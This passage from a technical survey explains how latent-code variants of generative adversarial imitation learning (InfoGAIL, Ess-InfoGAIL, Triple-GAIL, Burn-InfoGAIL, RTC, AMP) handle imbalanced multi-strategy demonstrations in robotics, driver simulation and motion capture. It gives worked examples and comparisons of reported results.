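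An ordinary random draw blocks the gradient, because a small change in $p_i$ usually leaves the chosen code unchanged. Elastic-InfoGAN therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax distribution, which replaces the choice of one code with a vector of weights:

$$c_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Each $g_i$ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, so code $i$ has the largest $\log p_i + g_i$ with probability exactly $p_i$. A lower temperature $\tau$ brings the vector closer to a choice of one code. For example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and noise values of 0.3 and 1.0, the weights are 0.82 and 0.18 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the first weight is practically 1. The vector changes smoothly with $p_i$, so a gradient can reach the probabilities.

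In the 90–10 example, GAIL's reward would push the code probabilities towards the correct split if each strategy already had its own code. When both codes are equally likely, the best discriminator gives A a reward of 1.03 and B a reward of 0.18, which favours using A's code more often. The rewards become equal when A's code has a probability of 0.9.

The information term can push the code probabilities toward equal values. It contains the entropy $H(c)$, which is constant if the probabilities are fixed but otherwise is largest when they are equal. If training also adjusted the probabilities to raise $H(c)$, with a weight of 1, the example would settle at about 65–35 instead of 90–10.

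Ojha and colleagues tested each part of their method on five image collections. They measured normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if the codes are unrelated to the true categories and 1 if they correspond perfectly. A classifier trained on labelled images assigned each generated image to a category.

| Images | Equal probabilities | True probabilities | Learned probabilities | Learned, with contrastive loss |
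|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.777 | 0.783 | 0.836 | 0.889 |
| Faces | 0.666 | 0.694 | 0.760 | 0.792 |
| Cars | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.400 | 0.850 |
| Chairs | 0.253 | 0.174 | 0.236 | 0.650 |
| Objects of five types | 0.638 | 0.549 | 0.603 | 0.790 |

Learning the probabilities helped with digits and faces but made the other three results worse, and even using the true probabilities lowered the score on those three. The large gains came from the contrastive loss, which trains the code predictor to treat two altered copies of one picture as similar and two different pictures as dissimilar. The right frequencies don't specify which differences the codes should represent, and without the contrastive loss, the codes sometimes sorted cars by the direction they faced instead of by model.

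### Ess-InfoGAIL

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) applied the learned probabilities to imitation and added a few labels. Its policy also takes a discrete code $c$, which selects a skill such as running forwards, and a continuous code $\epsilon$, which varies the style within that skill. The demonstrations consist of a large unlabelled set, in which some strategies occur more often than others, and a small labelled set, 0.5% to 2% of the data, in which all occur equally often.

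Unlike InfoGAIL's code predictor, this one also trains on demonstrations. The semi-supervised term for the skill code therefore has two parts:

$$L_{IS} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}[\log Q(y \mid s,a)] + H(y) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log Q(c \mid s,a)] + H(c)$$

Here $y$ is the label of a demonstration. The predictor learns from the first expectation, as an ordinary classifier does, and the policy learns from the second. The policy now earns little if it produces a second variant of A under B's code. Suppose the predictor gives the correct strategy a probability of 0.92. Under B's code, the policy earns $\ln 0.92 = -0.08$ for B but only $\ln 0.08 = -2.53$ for any variant of A.

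The predictor also learns from the unlabelled demonstrations, through regularised information maximisation (RIM), a clustering technique that maximises

$$L_{RIM} = -\frac1N\sum_i H\big(Q(\hat y \mid s_i,a_i)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\hat y)\,\|\,p(c)\big) - R$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label and $N$ is the number of unlabelled pairs. The first term rewards a confident prediction for every pair, which keeps the boundaries between strategies away from dense groups of data. The second compares the average prediction, $Q(\hat y)$, with the learned code probabilities. The last, $R$, penalises large network weights.

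In the 90–10 example, a predictor that sorts the demonstrations correctly has an average prediction of (0.9, 0.1). If the code probabilities are also 0.9 and 0.1, its KL penalty is zero, while a predictor that splits the data in half has a penalty of 0.51. If the code probabilities are instead fixed at 0.5 each, the correct predictor has a penalty of 0.37 and the one that splits the data in half has none.

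The full objective adds these terms to GAIL's, with $L_I(\epsilon)$ as InfoGAIL's information bound for the style code:

$$\min_{\pi,Q,p(c)}\max_D\; V_{\mathrm{GAIL}} - \lambda_1 L_I(\epsilon) - \lambda_2 L_{IS} - \lambda_3 L_{RIM}$$

Each round of training draws both codes, runs the policy, and updates the discriminator, then the predictor, and finally the policy and the code probabilities together. The gradient reaches the probabilities through the code that the policy receives as input, so it doesn't have to pass through the simulator.

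### Results on five simulated tasks

The first task has four circular paths, two of them rare. In Reacher, an arm moves to one of six targets that the policy cannot see, and in Pusher, an arm pushes a cylinder to one of six places. A walker and a humanoid run forwards, run backwards or balance. The most common strategy outnumbered the rarest by 20 to 1 on the circular paths and by 100 to 1 in the other tasks. Fu and colleagues used ten random seeds with 50 episodes each, and again measured NMI with a trained classifier.

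| Method | Paths | Reacher | Pusher | Walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.392 | 0.153 | 0.376 | 0.439 | 0.388 |
| InfoGAIL | 0.742 | 0.301 | 0.604 | 0.657 | 0.550 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL (learned probabilities, contrastive loss, no labels) | 0.773 | 0.311 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| ACGAIL (labels on all data) | 0.783 | 0.537 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without learned probabilities | 0.892 | 0.607 | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.638 |
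| Ess-InfoGAIL without RIM | 0.893 | 0.575 | 0.875 | 0.715 | 0.642 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.910 | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.696 |

Ess-InfoGAIL came first on every task, and most of its advantage seems to come from the labels. Averaged over the five tasks, InfoGAIL scored 0.571 and Elastic-InfoGAIL 0.570, so learning the probabilities without labels made no difference. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.747 with fixed probabilities and 0.786 with learned ones, so the fixed version had about four fifths of the gain over InfoGAIL. Fu and colleagues did not test RIM without labels, so its separate contribution is uncertain.

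NMI measures how well the strategies are separated, not how well the policy performs each one. Task reward does measure performance, and on a normalised scale Ess-InfoGAIL's was at least 0.91 on every task, while InfoGAIL's was between 0.16 and 0.55. This gap may exaggerate InfoGAIL's failure. On the paths, InfoGAIL and ACGAIL had similar NMI, but InfoGAIL's reward was 0.16 and ACGAIL's was 0.54. InfoGAIL assigns codes to strategies arbitrarily. Vahabpour and colleagues matched codes to strategies before calculating the reward, but Fu and colleagues describe no such step, so a good path under the "wrong" code may have counted as a failure.

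The theory predicts that InfoGAIL will do poorly on Reacher, where two targets were common, two were a tenth as common and two were a hundredth as common. With six equal codes, one for each target, the JS divergence would be 0.20, but it would be only 0.036 if the policy visited just the two common targets. Consistent with this, Fu and colleagues report that policies without labels reached only a few of the targets.

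Their tests of different degrees of imbalance do not show how much of this failure was due to imbalance. When the ratio between the most common and rarest targets rose from 20 to 200, NMI fell from 0.328 to 0.291 for InfoGAIL and from 0.704 to 0.625 for Ess-InfoGAIL. InfoGAIL already did badly at the lowest ratio, but even at that ratio the two common targets supplied 87% of the demonstrations. The paper reports no run with equally frequent targets, which would have shown how well InfoGAIL does on this task without imbalance. InfoGAIL also did badly in Vahabpour and colleagues' tests, where the strategies were equally frequent.

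Another test varied the number of targets from two to twelve. Ess-InfoGAIL's NMI fell from 0.711 to 0.613 as targets were added, while InfoGAIL's stayed near 0.3. The paper's second measure is the average entropy of strategies within each code and of codes within each strategy. It is hard to interpret here because InfoGAIL's value for two targets is 1.031, which is above the maximum entropy for two categories (0.693 nats, or 1 bit). The calculation must have used more categories or something other than a plain average.

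### Recordings of real dogs

Fu's group had trained all the experts in these tests, so it already knew every label. In *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to motion capture of real dogs. They manually cut out and labelled less than 5% of the recordings as walk, pace, trot, canter or jump, then duplicated labelled clips to even out the categories.

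This version drops Gumbel-Softmax. It runs the predictor on the unlabelled recordings and uses the average prediction as the code probabilities. If the predictor assigns 3% of the recordings to jumping, 3% of the policy's rollouts use the jumping code. The method is simpler, but a mistake can reinforce itself. If the predictor mistook most jumps for cantering, few rollouts would train the policy to jump. The KL term in RIM cannot correct this because the average prediction and the code probabilities are now equal by definition, so only the labelled clips counteract the mistake.

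The study compared the method with GAIL, InfoGAIL and ACGAIL, and the method had the highest NMI and the lowest average entropy. InfoGAIL treated a fast trot and a slow trot as separate behaviours, the same failure as in the 90–10 example, where two codes represent variants of one strategy. Fu and colleagues had even given InfoGAIL an extra reward for diversity, but that reward does not favour differences in gait over differences in speed.

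The skills also worked outside the simulator. A second policy used a depth camera to choose codes and speeds, and steered a four-legged robot round a course of six obstacles with a success rate above 78%. The policy used only trotting, cantering and jumping, so the course did not test the other two gaits.

### Labels on every demonstration

If every demonstration has a label, the discriminator can check whether the policy follows the right strategy. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) gave the label to both the policy and the discriminator, a method later papers call conditional GAIL. When the label is "running to the left", the discriminator compares the policy's behavior only with demonstrations of running to the left.

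The code prior matters much less here. Suppose training draws A and B equally often from both the labelled demonstrations and the policy. A policy that performs each strategy under its own label then has a divergence of zero, although the expert uses A nine times as often as B. A policy that performs A under both labels has a divergence of 0.347, as in the VAE-GAIL example with two equally common strategies. Without labels, performing only A gives a divergence of 0.036.

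Merel and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run straight, veer left or veer right, using 286 frames of motion capture, which is less than ten seconds. The movement label changed at random every five seconds during training, and the humanoid learned to switch between the three movements. Switching between separately trained policies had not worked reliably, because each policy encountered states absent from its training. Merel and colleagues judged the movements by eye and reported no measure of how well each label worked.

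ACGAIL trains its discriminator to classify whether a state-action pair looks like the expert's, without giving it the label. A separate classifier, which shares parameters with the discriminator, predicts the label, and the policy receives reward from both. This design brings back the mismatch in frequencies, since the discriminator still compares the pooled behaviour of all strategies.

On the walker and the humanoid, ACGAIL did no better than InfoGAIL, even though all its data was labelled. Fu and colleagues suggest that the unequal data hindered its classifier. Their own method, Ess-InfoGAIL, used a small set of labels with equal amounts for each strategy, which may explain part of its advantage over ACGAIL. Resampling ACGAIL's labels to equal amounts would have been a fairer test, so the result is better evidence that balanced labels help than that a few labels are enough.

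*BAGAIL* (2024) addresses the same weakness. A policy that earns separate rewards for realism and for the correct label can earn the realism reward by performing strategy A convincingly when given the label for strategy B. *BAGAIL* changes the discriminator's output so that only realistic behaviour of the correct strategy earns a reward. Training starts with behaviour cloning conditioned on the label. In experiments with unequal demonstrations, each strategy came close to the expert's standard, and the results were more stable than those of other methods.

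Some recent work on humanoid robots gives each skill its own discriminator. *SkillX* (2026), which trains a humanoid to play football, uses one shared policy and rewards it according to the discriminator for the commanded skill. It argues that a single discriminator for all skills can give ambiguous guidance about style. It excludes movements that span a change of command from the discriminators' training, because they belong to neither skill. As in conditional GAIL, each skill is judged separately, so common skills do not outweigh a rare one. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* points out that collapse can still happen within a category. For example, a policy could learn only one way of kicking from examples of five.

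### Choosing the strategy from the situation

All these methods leave the choice of code to a user or a random draw. A driver's choice depends on the traffic, so a random code could order a lane change into an occupied lane. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Triple-GAIL*, added a selector $C(c \mid s,a)$, a network that picks the label from the current state and the previous action. The discriminator judges state, action and label together:

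$$\min_{\pi,C}\max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D] + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D)] + (1-\omega)\,\mathbb{E}_{C}[\log(1-D)] + \lambda_E R_E + \lambda_G R_G - \lambda_H H(\pi)$$

The second expectation covers the policy's actions for a given label, and the third covers the selector's labels for a given action. The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1. On their own, the three adversarial terms only make the weighted average of the two distributions match the expert's. If the expert produces some combination 30% of the time and $\omega$ is one half, the policy could produce it 40% of the time and the selector 20%. $R_E$ and $R_G$ rule out such mismatches by penalising the selector for wrong labels, $R_E$ on the demonstrations and $R_G$ on the policy's rollouts. Fei and colleagues prove that the full objective has a single equilibrium, at which both distributions equal the expert's.

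They tested the method on recorded motorway traffic, using rules to label each manoeuvre as a left lane change, lane keeping or a right lane change. Conditional GAIL got its labels from a separately trained classifier. In the table, success means driving the road section without a collision, and the last three columns give the KL divergence between the learned and recorded positions.

| Method | Success | Distance (m) | Left | Keep | Right |
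|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 73.9% | 168 | 1,764 | 1,893 | 606 |
| Conditional GAIL | 65.5% | 150 | 1,297 | 1,892 | 977 |
| Triple-GAIL | 80.9% | 180 | 447 | 685 | 392 |

GAIL's trajectories did not correspond to the labels. Conditional GAIL separated the three manoeuvres clearly but crashed more often than GAIL did. Its classifier picked the right label 83.2% of the time, compared with 90.7% for Triple-GAIL's selector. The selector's accuracy fell to 69.6% without $R_E$ and to 81.3% without $R_G$.

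A small strategy game helps to separate errors in choosing a strategy from errors in carrying it out. The demonstrations contained one strategy for each of two built-in opponents, and the expert won 95% and 91% of games when it used the right one. Triple-GAIL won 74% and 68% when its selector chose the strategy, and 79% and 76% when Fei and colleagues supplied the correct labels. Most of its gap to the expert therefore came from carrying out the strategies less well. Conditional GAIL with correct labels won only 70% and 63%, so training the selector and the policy together also seems to have improved the policy itself.

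These results come from balanced data. The driving set contained 50 trajectories for each manoeuvre, although lane keeping is far more common on real roads. Fei and colleagues also did not compare labels with unlabelled codes, because they left out InfoGAIL on the grounds that a person has to choose its code.

### What labels settle and what they cost

Labels specify which differences count as strategies and how many strategies there are. Unlabelled demonstrations often leave both open, as Locatello and colleagues' theorem illustrates. Training on labelled gaits does not encourage a predictor to use separate codes for fast and slow trotting. But if five gaits are labelled and the demonstrations include a sixth, the sixth has no code, and RIM pushes the predictor to assign it confidently to one of the other five. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs labelled examples of every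 category and a fixed number of categories.

The share of labelled data also understates the work involved. In Reacher, labelling 0.5% of the data gave the predictor an accuracy of nearly 92%. By the paper's figures, that is about ten labelled episodes for each target, whereas at the most extreme imbalance the unlabelled data contained only about two episodes for each of the rarest targets. Someone starting from raw recordings would have to find ten examples of each rare strategy. If a strategy occurs in one recording out of ten, that means searching about 100 recordings. At the frequency of the rarest Reacher targets in the main experiment, it would mean searching about 2,200.

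A task reward can replace some of this information. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (Mo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) builds on adversarial motion priors, a relative of GAIL in which a discriminator rewards natural movement and a separate reward defines the task. The method gives more weight to recorded movements that suit the current situation, which it learns to identify from the policy's own movements that earned more reward than expected. To count A and B equally in a situation that calls for both, a 90–10 data set needs a weight of 0.56 on each example of A and 5 on each example of B.

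The reweighted version earned higher returns than the ordinary one on all five simulated tasks, and Mo and colleagues report that it stayed robust when they made the recordings severely unbalanced. It needs no labels, but it keeps a rare movement only if it helps with the task. If passing on either side earns the same reward, the task reward does not help preserve the rarer side.

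## Evidence from modelling drivers

The driving experiments of Li and colleagues covered single manoeuvres of 100 frames each. Developers who test self-driving cars in simulation need other road users that behave plausibly for longer. They often start from a recorded scene and let a policy take over from some of the drivers, so the policy's code should match the driving style of the driver it replaces. InfoGAIL draws its code at random, so a car whose driver has kept a long gap for several seconds might suddenly close up on the car ahead. Recorded traffic also contains an unknown number of driving styles, unlike data from simulated experts.

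### Taking over from the expert

Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*, adapted InfoGAIL to this situation. In their method, Burn-InfoGAIL, the expert drives for the first five seconds, a stretch they call the burn-in demonstration. The code predictor $Q$ guesses a code from each state-action pair in that stretch, and the most frequent guess becomes the policy's code for the rest of the run. $Q$ then has to recover the same code from the policy's own driving. With $f$ as the Wasserstein critic, the objective amounts to

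$$\min_{\pi,Q}\max_f\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[f(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid s,a)] - \lambda H(\bar Q)$$

where $c$ is the code from the burn-in and $\bar Q$ is the predictor's average output over all burn-in demonstrations. The first two terms reward imitation, and the third rewards driving that reveals the code.

The last term has no counterpart in ordinary InfoGAIL, where the user fixes the code probabilities and their entropy is constant. Here the predictor produces the codes it later has to predict, so it could reach perfect accuracy by giving every driver the same code. When Kuefler and Kochenderfer set $\lambda$ to zero, it did so, and its codes carried no information about driving style. With $\lambda$ at 500, both its accuracy and its agreement with the true styles rose during training.

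Such a large weight practically forces the codes to be equally common. In the 90–10 example, codes that matched the two styles would lose 184 on the entropy term at a weight of 500, while a predictor that guesses blindly between the two codes loses 0.69. The method would therefore tend to split the common style, as InfoGAIL can with equal codes. Kuefler and Kochenderfer assumed equally common styles and left other distributions to future work.

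The objective also does not require a code to represent a driving style. The policy starts where the expert stopped, so the predictor can easily recognise any trait, such as speed, that carries over into the policy's driving.

### Four simulated styles

Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested the method on an oval track full of cars that followed standard rules for acceleration and lane changes. Different settings of these rules produced four driving styles: aggressive (fast, with short gaps), speeder (fast, with long gaps), tailgater (slow, with short gaps) and passive (slow, with long gaps). Desired speeds also varied at random within each style. The training set had 960 five-second demonstrations, and the validation set had 480.

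To test whether the codes matched the styles, they applied each predictor to the validation demonstrations and calculated the adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

| Method | Uses style labels | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | No | 0.00 |
| InfoGAIL | No | 0.16 |
| VAE codes, grouped by K-means | No | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | No | 0.38 |
| VAE codes, classified by an SVM | Yes | 0.22 |
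| SVM | Yes | 0.95 |

Burn-InfoGAIL's score of 0.38 is more than double InfoGAIL's, but still low. A code that only separated fast drivers from slow ones would score about 0.5 or more, depending on how the measure is normalised. The SVM scored 0.95, so five seconds of driving contain nearly all the information needed to identify the style. Kuefler and Kochenderfer also picked the trained model with the highest AMI for this test, a choice that requires the true labels.

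They then fixed the code by hand and ran the policy ten times with each code, always from the same starting scene. Under one code the car changed lanes often and drove furthest. Under another it changed lanes less and drove less far, and the other two codes mostly fell in between. This suggests that the codes ordered drivers from fast to slow and did not clearly distinguish gap from speed.

For the long-horizon test, the researchers ran each policy for 30 seconds from 1,000 starting points and compared its speed and position with how the expert drove from the same points. Burn-InfoGAIL had the lowest error over the longest period. GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards average driving. A cloned policy with a VAE code held the right speed but ran off the road. The next table gives the share of time each policy spent in undesirable situations.

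| Method | Off the road | In collision | Reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| Cloned policy with VAE code | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

Even Burn-InfoGAIL was far from competent. Its cars spent about two of every 30 seconds off the road, while the experts' rates were negligible. However, the runs continued after a mishap, so a single early error could count for many steps.

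Kuefler and Kochenderfer attribute GAIL's drift to its "mode-seeking nature", although a drift towards the average is a blending of driving styles, whereas mode-seeking would favour one of them. Reversing could also explain the drift, because a car that spends 18% of its time going backwards has a lower average speed whatever its driving style.

The errors in speed and position are also a poor measure of coverage. A version of InfoGAIL with one perfect code per style would still give three out of four drivers the wrong code, because it draws codes at random. The comparison therefore shows that choosing a code to suit the driver helps the model continue a recording, but not whether the model keeps every style.

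### Recorded highway traffic

Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe Burn-InfoGAIL alongside several versions of GAIL without codes. The experiments mentioned in their abstract on NGSIM, a set of traffic recordings from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101 in Los Angeles, cover only the versions without codes. For Burn-InfoGAIL, the article repeats the results from the oval track.

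The NGSIM tests still give some idea of how well GAIL imitates real drivers. Cars driven by GAIL policies collided and left the road less often than those driven by cloned policies. A GAIL policy with a memory of earlier observations came closer to the recorded traffic than the cloned policies on every safety measure except hard braking. Real drivers sometimes brake hard, but this policy rarely did, so it had lost some rare behaviour that a safety test would need.

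A policy trained to control one car did badly when it controlled many. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore trained a shared policy for up to 100 cars at once (PS-GAIL), and a version with extra penalties for collisions, leaving the road and hard braking (RAIL). RAIL followed the recorded paths most closely and had the fewest collisions. Its low rate of hard braking is harder to interpret because the penalty discourages hard braking even where a human driver would brake hard.

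*Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*, an earlier paper on RAIL (2019), also compared the speeds of all simulated cars with those in the recordings, and RAIL's distribution was closer to the recorded one than PS-GAIL's. Such a comparison can reveal missing fast or slow driving without any codes or labels but, as in the bridge example, not whether each driver is consistent, since cars that alternate between fast and slow can produce the same distribution as drivers who each keep to one speed.

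In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) added a continuous code to AIRL, a method related to GAIL that also learns a reward function. They trained an encoder to infer the code from each driver's trajectory. On recordings of German motorways, the average distance between simulated and recorded positions fell from 5.03 metres without the code to 4.93 with it, a 2% improvement, but the paper does not report variation between runs. The improvement was larger for aircraft near airports, where the distance fell from 670 metres to 596. Neither data set includes true style labels, so the codes cannot be checked against them.

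### When a code contains the future

An encoder that receives a whole recorded trajectory can encode more than the driver's style. In *Hierarchical Imitation Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Igl, Shah and colleagues (2023) give the example of a traffic light that is red half the time and that drivers always obey. The encoder can give code 0 to every driver who stopped and code 1 to every driver who went. A policy that follows the code and ignores the light then reproduces every recording perfectly. In a new simulation there is no recording to encode, so the code comes from the prior, which produces each value half the time regardless of the light, and the policy drives through half of all red lights.

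A better code records only the driver's own contribution. Suppose that drivers disregard the light 5% of the time, either going on red or stopping on green. If code 1 means that the driver disregards the light, the policy can reproduce every recording, but its action must still depend on the light. Drawing code 1 in 5% of simulations then gives the right behaviour. Both kinds of code work equally well for reconstruction, but a code for stopping or going carries 0.69 nats, while a code for disregarding the light carries only 0.20. The KL penalty in a VAE therefore favours the code for disregarding the light, but it may be too weak to prevent the leak.

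Igl and colleagues also prove a general result. Let $s$ be the state, $a$ the recorded action, $\hat a$ the policy's action in a new simulation and $c$ the code. The theorem assumes perfect reconstruction, and that the code determines the action to the same degree in simulation as in training. Then

$$H(a \mid c) < I(s;a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(s;\hat a) < I(s;a)$$

The policy responds less to its surroundings than the real driver did if, once the code is known, the remaining uncertainty about the action is less than the information the surroundings carried about it. With 5% inattention, the traffic light carries 0.49 nats of information about the action. A code for stopping or going leaves no uncertainty, so it meets this condition, and in simulation the action becomes independent of the light. A code for attention leaves 0.69 nats of uncertainty, which is too much to meet the condition.

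This leak affects only some of the methods. InfoGAIL draws its code before the drive begins, and Burn-InfoGAIL infers it from the past, so neither code can contain later events. VAE-GAIL encodes whole demonstrations, but Igl and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues considered only deterministic environments, where there are no chance events to leak. A code inferred from the past can miss what the driver intends, however, because five seconds on a straight road may not show that the driver is about to turn left at the next junction.

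### Training on codes that do not fit

The remedy, Robust Type Conditioning (RTC), exposes the policy to mismatched codes during training. For part of each batch, the encoder supplies the code, and the policy has to reproduce the recording and convince a discriminator. For the rest, the code comes from a learned prior. No recording belongs to such a code, so only the discriminator judges the result:

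$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RTC}} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(c \mid \tau)}\big[L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}}\big] + \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[\lambda L_{\mathrm{adv}}\big]$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ and $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$ are the reconstruction and KL terms of a VAE, and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is low when the discriminator classifies the driving as the expert's. The policy gets no information about where its code came from. If it follows a code for "go" at a red light, the discriminator penalises it, so the policy learns to take the light into account. Gruver and colleagues had already trained their policy on both kinds of code, but did not analyse this problem.

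Igl and colleagues tested RTC on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 487,000 nine-second segments of real driving. All the adversarial methods used a simulator that passes gradients from the discriminator back to the policy, so they did not need reinforcement learning. The baselines included plain GAIL, InfoGAIL, an autoencoder trained only on encoded codes, and *Symphony* (2022), which uses planned lane segments as hand-designed codes.

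In the table, the closest-path error measures coverage as the average distance between the recorded path and the nearest of 16 simulated ones. The last two columns give the JS divergence between simulated and recorded distributions, in thousandths. One is for the curvature of the lanes that drivers choose where roads branch, and the other is for the distance they travel. All values are averages over 20 training runs.

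| Method | Segments with a collision | Time off the road | Closest-path error (m) | Lane choice | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drivers | 1.16% | 0.68% | – | – | – |
| GAIL | 5.39% | 0.89% | 1.34 | 1.32 | 3.81 |
| *Symphony* | 6.39% | 0.90% | 1.40 | 0.97 | 6.44 |
| InfoGAIL, continuous code | 5.21% | 0.89% | 1.29 | 1.24 | 4.40 |
| InfoGAIL, discrete code | 4.82% | 0.84% | 1.35 | 0.77 | 4.01 |
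| Autoencoder without random codes | 35.08% | 1.83% | 1.12 | 1.76 | 2.54 |
| RTC, continuous code | 4.23% | 0.68% | 1.15 | 0.43 | 2.17 |
| RTC, discrete code | 4.21% | 0.74% | 1.12 | 0.89 | 2.56 |

The autoencoder tied for the best coverage but crashed in more than a third of the segments, which shows how serious the leak can be. RTC kept the coverage and reduced collisions to about 4%, still over three times the recorded rate.

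These are the most informative results for InfoGAIL on real driving. Its discrete code led to fewer collisions than GAIL, by a margin larger than the variation between runs would explain, but it did not improve the closest-path error or the match in distance covered. Lane choice looks better, at 0.77 against 1.32 for GAIL, but GAIL's runs varied so much on this measure (a standard deviation of 1.48) that the difference could be due to chance. Igl and colleagues explain that InfoGAIL's extra term ensures that the code contains some information, but not that the information is useful. In a smaller test, where an expert chose one of two moving goals 75% of the time, InfoGAIL did worse at the task than GAIL and matched the expert's choices no better.

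The closest-path error can overstate coverage, because one good path out of 16 is enough for a low error. A policy that turns left in only 10% of its runs has an 81% chance of producing at least one left turn in 16 attempts, so the error hardly distinguishes it from a policy that turns left half the time. The autoencoder could score so well despite its crashes for the same reason.

### Spread and intention

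Recordings like Waymo's can show whether simulated traffic as a whole has the same spread of speeds, turns and gaps as real traffic. They are less suited to checking whether the spread is right in a given situation, because each scene has only one recorded outcome. Suppose nearly all drivers turn right at one junction and nearly all go straight at another, equally busy one. A policy that turns right half the time at both matches the pooled distribution but is wrong at each junction. Igl and colleagues leave matching the distribution in each situation to future work.

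Researchers also cannot tell from the recordings whether a code corresponds to a driver's intention. A cautious driver and one looking for an exit may both drive slowly, and their driving may be identical for nine seconds. Kuefler and Kochenderfer could compare codes with styles only because they had assigned the styles themselves. The manoeuvre labels in the Triple-GAIL study do not record intention either, since they describe only what the car did.

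In traffic simulation, one policy often controls every car, so if it collapses, all the cars may respond to a situation in the same way, as *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns. A recent measurement suggests that adversarial training still narrows behaviour. In *DecompGAIL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained SMART, a traffic model trained by behaviour cloning, with a form of GAIL that has no latent code. Their discriminator scores each car in relation to the road and to each neighbour separately, so that a car does not lose reward when two of its neighbours collide. This raised SMART's score on Waymo's realism benchmark from 0.7814 to 0.7864, higher than any of the models they compared it with.

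The benchmark compares the simulations of each scene with the single recorded outcome, so it can miss the loss of other plausible outcomes. In *Flow-ERD*, Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the average distance between different simulations of the same scene. This distance was 0.1655 for SMART and 14% lower for DecompGAIL, at 0.1420, the lowest value of any model they tested. Three non-adversarial methods of fine-tuning SMART also reduced the distance, by 4% to 10%, so adversarial training is not the only cause of narrowing. A single-peaked policy cannot be the cause of the narrowing either, because SMART chooses each movement from a list and can give high probability to several very different movements.

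Hwang and colleagues caution that their measure can't separate real variety from errors, since a car that drifts off course also increases the distance between simulations. Part of the drop may come from better driving, and the figure doesn't show whether any particular manoeuvre disappeared. The closest-path error doesn't settle the question. DecompGAIL's error was higher than SMART's on the official test set (1.42 metres against 1.39), which Guo and colleagues attribute to its matching overall distributions instead of individual paths, but lower on Hwang and colleagues' validation scenes (1.29 against 1.32).

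## Experiments with large sets of behaviours

Most experiments on latent codes have used between two and six strategies. Wang and colleagues had 60 demonstrators for their walker, but they scored its speed rather than its gait. Motion capture libraries for animated characters provide a harder test because they can contain dozens or hundreds of clips. Researchers can also check the policy's movements against this list of clips.

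### GAIL on motion-capture clips

*AMP* (Peng, Ma et al., 2021) adapted GAIL to these libraries and called the learned discriminator an adversarial motion prior. A clip records how a body moves but not the forces behind the movement, so there are no expert actions to compare. The discriminator instead classifies transitions, pairs of successive states $(s,s')$. Each training episode starts from a random moment in the clips, so the policy encounters every recorded movement but does not have to continue any of them.

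AMP has no latent code. Its policy earns a task reward, for example for moving at a given speed, plus a style reward from the discriminator:

$$r(s,s') = \max\big[0,\; 1-\tfrac14\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

Here $D$ is a score rather than a probability, and training pushes it towards 1 for recorded transitions and towards −1 for the policy's. Peng and colleagues chose this form to avoid vanishing gradients, but it also limits the reward for a neglected behaviour. Suppose two behaviours are equally common in the clips and the policy uses one of them 99% of the time. With the best discriminator, the neglected behaviour's reward is 0.44 higher than the other's, which is close to the maximum difference. Under Ho and Ermon's reward, the difference is 3.52 and would keep growing if the policy used the neglected behaviour even less.

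The largest library had 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, about seven minutes in total. When the task was to move at a target speed, the policy walked at 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5. Policies trained only on walking clips never ran, even when the target speed required it. One policy can therefore keep several gaits from a library, but here the task required each of them. The policy also received the target speed as an input, which worked much like a label.

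A policy can more easily lose a behaviour that no task requires. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that when the library of clips is large and varied, the policy tends to imitate a small subset and may ignore clips that would suit the task better. They do not report how many clips it ignores.

### A code for 187 clips

In *ASE*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2022) dropped the task from the first stage of training and added a latent code. They trained a simulated humanoid with a sword and shield on 187 motion clips, about half an hour in total, over ten years of simulated time. They used InfoGAIL's reward but applied it to state transitions instead of state-action pairs.

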